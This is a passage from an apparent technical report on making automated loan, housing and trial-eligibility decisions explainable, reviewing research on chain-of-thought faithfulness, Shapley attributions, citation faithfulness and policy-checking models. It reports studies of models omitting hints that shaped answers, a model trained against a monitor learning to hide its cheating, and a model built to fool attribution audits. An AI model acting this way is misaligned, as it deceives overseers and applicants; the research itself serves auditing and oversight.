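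Measured rates also depend on how the chains are judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged planted hints in 69.7% of cases when a Claude Sonnet model judged the chains, and in 82.6% when a different automated method did. The results differed most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Both figures are well above the 25% and 39% from 2025, but the tests and judges differ, so the comparison does not establish how much models have improved.

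Developers' own documents offer limited help. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Its earlier tests depended on models misusing hints, which it no longer regularly saw. Newer Claude models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

### The case against hint tests

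Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete chain with an unfaithful one. A model performs many computations at once, so any readable account must leave some out. A chain that omits the hint may still correctly report other factors that mattered.

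The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small models, using three kinds of hint: a suggestion from a Stanford professor, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the chains failed in every setting. They then tested the failed chains in two other ways. First, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one, so the text had contributed to those answers. Second, they adjusted the model's weights to make it forget one step at a time, then asked the question again without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

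Next, they asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If n chains follow the hint and c of them mention it, the probability that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two chains in ten mention the hint, one chain has a 20% chance of mentioning it, but five chains drawn from the ten have a 78% chance of including at least one mention. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B had close to a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 chains, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and the black squares, sampling more chains barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava infer that some omissions come from selecting what to include, since the model can mention the hint but often doesn't.

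Their last experiment separated two ways a hint can affect an answer. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the suggested answer when the hint is added to the question but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question is left without the hint but the original chain is replaced by one written under the hint's influence. If the probability rises from 10% to 30% with the hint alone and from 10% to 45% with the new chain alone, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 35. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The results for two larger models were similar, with some exceptions.

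These experiments show that a chain can influence the answer while omitting something important, so failing a hint test doesn't mean that every stated reason is false. The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was inaccurate, with 36% precision and 31% recall. But when Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions.

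For someone refused a loan, though, an incomplete explanation can be as harmful as a false one. Suppose the neighbourhood figures lead a model to write a harsh assessment of an applicant's debts, and that assessment leads to the refusal. The debts helped cause the refusal, but the applicant would never learn that the neighbourhood did too. She also receives one chain, not the 16 that Gemma needed. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and they recommend using several tests together.

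### Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive finding. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in at most two features, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its original answer.

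The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Most of the results concern explanations written for users, but Mayne and colleagues report the same conclusion for chains of thought. They also report positive results from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which ran a similar test with human participants as well as language models.

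To test whether models' explanations drew on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation that an unrelated model had written for the same answer. The score fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The drop suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might have produced, so the main score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

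Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

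Mayne and colleagues show that explanations are informative on average, but they warn that this may not be enough where every case matters, as it does with refusal letters.

### Monitoring a model and informing an applicant

A person or program monitoring chains of thought for misconduct, such as an agent planning to cheat on a task, does not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. A plan to falsify a test result is reason enough to investigate, whatever else the chain omits. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that chains revealed cheating during training. Barez and colleagues report the argument that misconduct requiring complicated planning is easier to catch, because the model needs to write the plan down to carry it out.

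A chain of thought is less useful to a monitor when the model can act on information without planning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether models had tailored their answers to a preference. Given both the answer and the chain, it ranked a tailored case above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the chain added only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when a tool supplied it. Relying on an applicant's religion or address takes no planning either, so a lender should expect the same difficulty.

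Using the same chain of thought to explain decisions to customers and to monitor the model can make it less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for chains that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write such chains while continuing to cheat. A company that sends chains to customers would be tempted to train its model to write polite and legally safe ones, and could then lose the remarks that would have alerted its auditors. The company would do better to avoid training the model on how its chains read, and to write the customer's letter separately.

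### Why users may see only a summary

Many commercial developers hide the original chain of thought from both the customer and the organisation running the system. They show a summary instead, usually written by another model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain as reasons for hiding it. Competitors can also use original chains to train their own models.

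When users see a summary of the chain of thought, a cause may be missing either because the model left it out of the chain or because the summary omitted it. Researchers outside the company cannot tell which happened, and they cannot fairly compare rates based on summaries with rates based on original chains.

The final answer may omit even more than the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains but in none of its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its chains and 5.3% of its answers. A company that stored only the answers would have lost almost every acknowledgement. A decision record should therefore indicate whether it contains the original chain, a summary or only the answer, because an auditor can draw different conclusions from each.

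### Checking a chain against internal activity

If a model's chain of thought is unreliable, researchers can examine its internal activity. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder translates this activity into English. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a short description. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

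In one case, a model ignored a tool's output and repeated its own earlier answer. The descriptions suggested that it was using a stored answer, and a separate analysis of the model's internal activity confirmed this. An auditor could also use such a description as a lead. If the description mentioned a loan applicant's neighbourhood but the chain of thought did not, she could change the neighbourhood data and see whether the decision changed.

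Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing a model's internal state from a description does not prove the description true. A sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing her. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers, but that figure does not measure how many of the statements in the descriptions are correct. Each tool also reads only one layer of the model, so it misses whatever happens elsewhere. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single claims.

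A different approach is to train a detector for unfaithful chains. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal states into associated words at several depths and at successive stages of the chain, then train a simple classifier on how these words differ between faithful and unfaithful chains. Words related to the question's context stayed prominent in faithful chains but faded early in unfaithful ones. In faithful chains, words related to checking also became more common later.

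The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains) was about 75% on a Qwen model and 74% on a Llama model. Guessing would give 50%, and a language model given only the text averaged about 57% on the Qwen chains. An error rate of one in four is too high for approving individual letters, but the detector could help select cases for closer review. It needs access to the model's internal states, which a company renting a model over the internet normally does not have. It also learns from chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it inherits any mistakes in the labels.

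### A rule for using chains in practice

An organisation can use an unverified chain of thought as a source of leads. An engineer may find a misread rule in it, a reviewer may find the page of the bank statement that needs checking, and an auditor may find a remark about an applicant's ethnicity that needs investigating. Each of them has to check the lead against the documents or by running the model again. The absence of suspicious remarks should not count in the system's favour.

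Once tested, a model's chain of thought can help staff draft the reasons for a decision. The tests must use the same model version, type of decision and method of receiving documents as real use. They should show that changing the cited facts changes the outcome where it should, and that changing uncited facts, such as the neighbourhood or the tone of the letter, does not. Good results support a claim about how often the stated reasons are right, but only for the factors tested. Staff still need to check the reasons in each refusal, and each new model version needs new tests.

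A chain of thought cannot show that nothing else affected the decision, or that a lender did not discriminate. It also should not be the only basis for a notice that must by law give the true principal reasons. An organisation that must send such a notice is safer dividing the work as in the housing case, where a rule system makes the decision.

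## Citing the inputs behind a decision

An explanation should name the facts that affected the decision and give the source of each. A rule system's trace lists the facts it tested. A scoring model combines all its inputs into one number, so a lender needs a way to divide that number among them. When a language model reads whole documents, it is difficult to find out which passages it used.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

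Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the participants, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, here the score of an approved reference applicant.

Suppose the reference applicant scores 700 and the refused applicant scores 640. The lender runs the model three times on the reference applicant's data, substituting first the refused applicant's income, then only her debt, then both.

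| Values taken from the refused applicant | Score | Points below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 0 |
| Income | 680 | 20 |
| Debt | 650 | 50 |
| Income and debt | 640 | 60 |

The separate effects overlap, so they add up to 70 points although the gap is only 60. Each input's share depends on which one changes first. If income changes first, it accounts for 20 points and debt for the remaining 40. If debt changes first, it accounts for 50 points and income for the remaining 10. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income receives (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points and debt receives (40 + 50) / 2 = 45.

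With K inputs, the share of input k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the change in the score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. The results for all the inputs add up to the whole gap. An exact calculation takes 2ᴷ runs of the model, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about a million for 20.

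Versions of the method differ in the values they use for inputs that have not yet changed. The calculation above, called baseline Shapley, uses the values of one reference applicant. SHAP, the attribution method that scored highest in the comparison by Sovrano and colleagues, averages over the values of many people.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the pass mark in the example is 645 and the refused applicant scored 640. An applicant with her income and the first reference's debt would score 680 and get the loan. Her score is 40 points lower than that applicant's, entirely because of debt. An applicant with her debt and the first reference's income would score 650 and also get the loan. Her score is 10 points lower than that applicant's, entirely because of income. Both comparisons use the same model and the same data about her, and both are arithmetically correct, but a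 notice based on the first would cite only debt, and a notice based on the second would cite only income.

The same thing happens in more realistic data. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her largest problem was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but it was her use of revolving credit when she was compared with narrowly passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average.

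US rules give lenders some choice in how they select the factors to cite. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two examples. A lender can cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Lenders can also use another method.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. A comparison with an outstanding applicant mostly shows how she differs from someone whose record she never needed to match. This argument narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups had narrowly passed. A lender should therefore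 fix its rule for choosing references before it sees any applicants, and store the references it used in the decision record. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison produced the most convenient reason.

### From attributions to principal reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo for turning attributions into a notice. The lender first chooses an approved reference. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as late payments, and calculates a baseline Shapley value for each factor. The factors with the largest values become the principal reasons.

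They tried it on simulated credit card data with ten inputs. The model gave one applicant an 85.8% chance of default, and the cutoff was 25%. Without grouping, three measures of late payment received 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and the length of her credit history received 26%. A notice listing the top four inputs would have mentioned late payments three times. With grouping, late payments received 76% and credit history 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favour.)

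A grouped factor can be too vague for a notice. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large share for revolving credit does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low. The lender can find out by lowering the balance, recalculating the percentage of credit used and running the model again.

If more late payments sometimes improved a credit score, even an accurate explanation would make no sense to the applicant. Nair and colleagues therefore trained a neural network in which predicted risk could only rise with late payments and credit inquiries, and only fall with a longer credit history. On test data, it ranked a defaulting customer as riskier than a non-defaulting one 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained network, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy in this case.

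Shanklin and colleagues examined the bank's procedure as a case study and found two weaknesses. The first is that the reference in the published example has a 1.6% chance of default, far below the 25% cutoff. A lender can easily fix this, since the procedure allows a closer reference.

The second weakness concerns factors that raise risk only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 units equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were a reporting error, correcting it would remove all 4 units, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

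Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, though in their example a notice with four reasons would have avoided the problem. When a lender has more candidate reasons than fit in the notice, it could calculate both rankings and have someone review the cases where they disagree.

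### Citing passages from documents

The simplest way to get citations from a language model that reads documents is to ask it to cite a passage after each statement. Software can then check the citations. For example, ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, uses a second model to judge whether each cited passage supports its statement.

The share of citations found to be unsupported depends heavily on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran several checkers on the same cited summaries of scientific papers. The checkers judged from about 3% to about 18% of the citations unsupported, depending on how strict they were. They mostly agreed on which citations were good but disagreed on which ones to flag. A supplier's claim that 97% of its citations are supported therefore means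 little unless the supplier names the checker.

Another approach measures which passages changed the output. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random selections of passages and records the change in the probability that the language model would write a given response. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive words or word parts. The method then fits a second, simple model that assigns a weight to each passage, with most weights at zero. The bank statement gets a large weight if removing it usually makes the probability fall sharply. The method takes many extra runs of the language model for each response, whereas asking for citations takes none.

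### Correct citations that are not faithful

A passage can support a statement without having caused it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that confirms it. If the model produced the answer from its training and found the passage afterwards, the citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't tell this from the text.

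A model cannot know a family's bank balance from its training, but it can take the balance from one document in the family's file and cite another. Suppose the application form and the bank statement both show $112,000, and the model takes the figure from the form but cites the statement. The citation would be correct, but if the family later sent a corrected statement showing $92,000, the model might still use the $112,000 from the form.

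*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some evidence of how a model decides to add a citation. The researchers swapped parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing can be a partly separate process that runs alongside answering. They tested one small model on simple questions, so other models may work differently.

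Legal citations have a similar weakness. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found that models cited the correct legal authority much more often than their verdicts depended on it.

### How often citations are unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a large model trained to give cited answers. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers into a passage the model had marked as relevant but not cited, then asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 57% now cited the altered passage for it. When they put the phrase in a random passage instead, 12% did.

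Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on a set based on web text.

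When the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for something else, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited those passages. The control showed that the rate was 100% without the planted words, so planting them did not increase it. Khan and Bhuyan say their main result could also mean that a model told to answer from the passages is simply citing a place where the words now appear.

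The researchers also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same base model to search for and give correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so rewarding correct answers did little or nothing to make the citations more faithful.

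In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test, replacing a figure, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. A model that repeated the false figure had used the passages, and one that gave the original figure had relied on memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the figures came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four largest of the six models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the figures they had remembered, about as often as for the figures they had read.

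These rates depend on the size of the change. When the false dates were only two to five years off, the rate for the largest Qwen model fell from 13.3% to 8.5%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has run this test on the strongest current ones.

Checking whether a passage supports a statement did not reveal which figures came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how often a check ranked a remembered figure as more suspect than one from the passages. A standard support checker averaged 51%, while guessing would score 50%. They explain that a model relying on memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is plausible in normal use but doesn't fit their test, where the cited passages contained a different figure and the checker still missed it. Comparing the numbers directly would have caught the mismatch, so software that checks citations of bank balances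 should also compare the numbers.

ContextCite also scored 51% on the only model it was tested on. Removing one passage changes little if other passages contain the same fact or the model learned it in training. The best method, which compared the model's confidence in the figure with and without the passages, averaged 79%, but more than half of the statements it flagged were false alarms.

Before using its own system, an agency can run the replacement test on it by changing the balance in a set of test files and checking whether the extracted figure changes too. It has to change the balance everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original date in the passages' titles, where models could read it, and this roughly doubled their measured rates. The agency should then change the balance in one document at a time to find out which document the model relies on.

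### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Researchers have several formulas for scoring how faithful a list of inputs is. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision it made, such as the probability of refusal, and let R be the inputs the explanation cites.

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(without R)

Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model receives only the cited inputs. A small fall is good because it means those inputs support the decision by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those inputs are removed, and here a large fall is good because it means the decision depended on them.

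Infidelity applies to attributions, which assign a number to each input:

Infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here I is a random change to the inputs, and φ · I is the change in the score that the attributions φ predict. The part in square brackets is the actual change. A lower value is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different numbers to the inputs, and each cites the two inputs with its highest numbers.

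| Explanation | Numbers assigned | Inputs cited | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. A is best on infidelity because its numbers match the effect of removing each input alone. C is best on comprehensiveness because removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the score from 20 to 1, although removing either one alone hardly changes it. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but does not show how often they occur in real models. A company could therefore try all three measures and advertise the one that favoured its product.

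### Choosing a measure for a notice

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is right for every explanation, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what is being claimed about the decision. A list of inputs could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The measure should therefore fit the claim made in the notice.

In the housing case, suppose a letter cites only the family's assets. The rule system would deny housing to an otherwise eligible family with those assets, so the letter gets a perfect score for sufficiency. But the system would also deny housing if the agency removed the assets and left the home, so the letter gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. A letter citing both grounds does well on both measures. The agency should use comprehensiveness, because the family needs to know every ground for the denial.

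Comprehensiveness is also a suitable test for a US adverse action notice, which must not leave out a principal reason. The lender can change the named factors to the values of someone who narrowly passed and check whether the applicant would then pass. If the applicant would still fail, the notice may be missing a principal reason. Naming more factors usually brings the applicant closer to passing, so a lender comparing two notices should give both the same number of reasons.

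Sufficiency is the better test when a notice states that one fact decided the outcome, as with Colorado's automatic denial factors. Infidelity makes sense only if the reader sees numbers, for example in a report to an auditor showing that debt lowered the applicant's score by 45 points. The random changes used to measure infidelity should then resemble differences between real applicants, since an attribution that accurately predicts the effects of tiny changes can be wrong about large ones.

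### Correlated inputs

Many inputs in credit data are correlated or depend on one another. Suppose an applicant owes $9,000 on a credit limit of $10,000. If an attribution method replaces only the percentage of credit used with the reference applicant's 20%, the model receives a record that no real person could have. Its training data contained no such records, so its output may be meaningless. Nair and colleagues therefore replace linked inputs together, as do Sudjianto and Burakov.

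Duplicated information causes another problem. If two inputs record the same missed payment, removing either one changes nothing, because the model can still use the other. A method that removes one input at a time would therefore show no effect from the missed payment. Shapley values avoid this error but split the effect between the two inputs, which can push both down the list of reasons. Grouping the two inputs also solves this problem.

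### Proxies and manipulated attributions

An attribution divides a score only among the inputs the model received. If a model never receives an applicant's ethnicity, the attribution for ethnicity is zero, even if the model uses her neighbourhood in a way that mostly harms one ethnic group. The attribution might correctly give the neighbourhood 30 points, but it cannot show that the neighbourhood is standing in for ethnicity. Grouping inputs can hide this further, for example if the lender puts neighbourhood figures in a factor called "property". To find proxies, the lender has to test how well its inputs predict the protected trait and compare results between groups. It also has to change suspicious inputs, as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage applications.

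A dishonest lender could also make attributions look innocent, most easily by choosing a convenient baseline. If the reference applicant lives in the same neighbourhood as the refused applicant, the neighbourhood receives no points, however much it affects the score.

A more elaborate trick is to build a model that detects the artificial records many attribution methods create and produces fair decisions for them, while still discriminating against real applicants. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against LIME and SHAP in 2020. An auditor can make both tricks harder by choosing the reference applicants herself and comparing decisions on pairs of realistic applications.

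### Values misread from documents

An attribution, like a rule system's trace, can be faithful even when the input was wrong. If software misreads a debt of $25,000 as $52,000, the applicant can't spot the mistake from a notice that lists only "amount of debt". The notice should therefore include the figure and its source, even where the law requires only the name of the factor.

Software can misread a number. Abbas and colleagues report that their program sometimes split numbers at the comma and read 4,000 as 000. Other mistakes are harder to detect because the number is real but the wrong one, such as a joint account holder's balance or a figure from the wrong month's statement.

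Language models can also overlook facts in their input. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had three small models choose among possible answers to a question, each with a short profile, and say what was missing from one they rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the profile. A benefits applicant might similarly receive a letter saying she had not sent a payslip when she had.

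Rastogi also added facts that really were missing and asked the models again. In one group of models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. An agency therefore can't assume that sending the missing document will change a model's decision, but it can test this with sample files.

For important figures, the record should also store an image of the exact line the software read. Showing people the figure and asking whether it is correct, as Huang and Grote suggest, would help here too, ideally before the agency decides.

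## Citing the policy rules behind a decision

A system can have all the facts right and still apply the wrong rule. An explanation should name each rule that affected the outcome, by clause and version, and connect it to the facts. How much a reader can trust that citation depends on what made the decision. In one design, a rule engine decides and records the rules as it applies them. In another, a language model reads the policy, decides and cites the rules itself. In a mixed design, a language model translates the policy text into logic, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from logical conditions) makes the decision.

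### When a rule engine decides

A rule engine's trace lists the rules the engine checked, the facts each rule tested and the results. In the housing case, the trace shows that the asset rule and the property rule each barred the family. If staff store the clause number with each coded rule, software can turn the trace into citations without a language model. These citations are faithful because the engine computed the decision from the results they report.

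The rules cited for a decision can be incomplete, because some engines stop at the first rule that matches and record only one ground for refusal. Arunkumar V analysed a synthetic gateway of this kind, which decides whether a software agent may use a tool. About 36% of the blocked combinations of facts had at least two reasons. In those cases, resolving one reason left the request blocked about 70% of the time. An agency should have its engine check every rule, even after one has settled the outcome.

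A system can also refuse a request when no rule fires, because deny-overrides requires at least one rule to permit it. The explanation then has to name the missing permission and its conditions, since "You are not an editor of this document" helps the user more than "no rule matched".

The engine follows the coded rules, which may lack an exception that the written policy contains. The decision record should therefore include the text of each policy clause next to its code so that a reviewer can compare them.

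### When a language model reads the policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model on the text of safety policies so that it recalls the relevant rules in its chain of thought before answering. Such a model might cite a clause that has changed since training. Policy-reading classifiers such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receive the policy along with each case, so a company can change the rules without retraining the model and can record which version the model received.

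*ConsisGuard* (2026) counts a rationale as grounded in a policy if it identifies the relevant risk, cites or paraphrases the rule and connects the rule to the input. A rationale can meet all three conditions even if the rule had no effect on the decision. The model can also misuse the policy. A grading guide in *AdaGuard* (2026) includes three such errors: applying a rule that is not in the policy, ignoring one that is, and importing assumptions from another policy. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* gives an example of the first error, in which a language model rejected a ten-year-old boy for a sleep apnoea trial because the criteria did not mention children, although they set no age limit.

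Researchers can test whether a rule affects a model's verdict by removing only that rule. *LPG* (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and removed only the rules they broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for checking policies, did so in only 36%.

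The same paper introduced a guard model, also called LPG, that was meant to depend more on the rules it receives. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by replacing the violated rule with one that allowed the same conduct. The guard correctly identified the position of the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time, but the replacement changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. The content of the cited rule therefore had little influence on the verdict.

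To rule out shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues also built 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each scenario broke one rule and complied with the other. For instance, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. A company that kept data for 400 days would break the first rule and comply with the second. A detector has to combine the rule with the scenario to judge all four pairings correctly, and guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of the sets.

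LPG succeeded in 1.0% of cases. A general model with 8 billion parameters got none right when it had to answer immediately, but scored 74.4% on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. Reasoning seems to help a model apply the rule it was given, although the sample was small and the written steps could still omit a cause of its answer.

Long policies cause further errors. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name every rule that a chatbot conversation had broken. The simplest policies had about 16 separate rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms that the model had to learn from the policy. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right rules.

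| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Checking one rule at a time helped most when rules depended on one another, partly because the researchers supplied the related rules in advance. A common error was applying an exception because one phrase resembled its condition. In a housing case, a model might similarly apply the exception for homes on the market because the family once mentioned moving.

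Language models also produced the answer key by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. Newer models may also do better. Even so, an organisation that uses a policy-reading model should have it check each rule separately and should not assume its list of citations is complete.

### When a language model translates and a solver decides

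VERDICT, the system for matching patients with clinical trials that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presents, limits the language model to reading and writing. It returns four things:

- the decision
- a trace, which is the logical derivation of the decision
- the assumptions, which are values that neither the record nor the rules for missing information supply
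- the pivotal conditions, which are the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision

First, a language model breaks the eligibility text into separate conditions and joins them in a formula, with a link from each condition to its source. For the housing rules, the formula would be

eligible = (assets ≤ $100,000) ∧ ¬(owns home ∧ home suitable ∧ ¬for sale) ∧ income rule met ∧ history rule met

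Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The model then searches the file for evidence on each condition, and VERDICT labels each value as observed, imputed or unresolved. In the housing case, the bank balance and home ownership are observed. The home's suitability is imputed from the regulation's presumption, and its sale status from the agency's default.

Next, the solver checks whether the formula can be true given the observed and imputed values. Assets of $112,000 make the formula false, so the solver denies the application. To find the pivotal conditions, the solver keeps the rules fixed and looks for the fewest values it must change to make the formula true. It needs two changes, one to the assets and one to ownership, suitability or sale status. Finally, a language model puts the result into words without making a new decision.

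If several sets of changes are equally small, the solver picks one. The family might then learn that they could show the home is unsuitable, but not that listing it for sale would also remove the bar. An agency that copies this design should list all the alternatives.

Unresolved values also need care, because the solver fills them in with whatever makes the person eligible. In one example, VERDICT found a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in his lungs eligible for a trial, although his age was the only entry requirement his record confirmed. It listed 12 items to check at a visit. This approach works for screening patients, but a housing agency would want proof of income before it approved anyone. How to treat missing information is therefore a policy choice, and strict defaults put people whose records contain little information at a disadvantage.

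The solver may also assign values to conditions that don't affect the result. Software should remove these before sending anyone an explanation, or an applicant could waste time looking for a document that isn't needed.

### How well VERDICT performed

The researchers tested VERDICT on 552 patient-trial pairs labeled by a majority vote of five GPT-5 judges, and on 363 pairs with official human judgments. They scored each system by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most eligible patients and is usually right when it calls a patient eligible.

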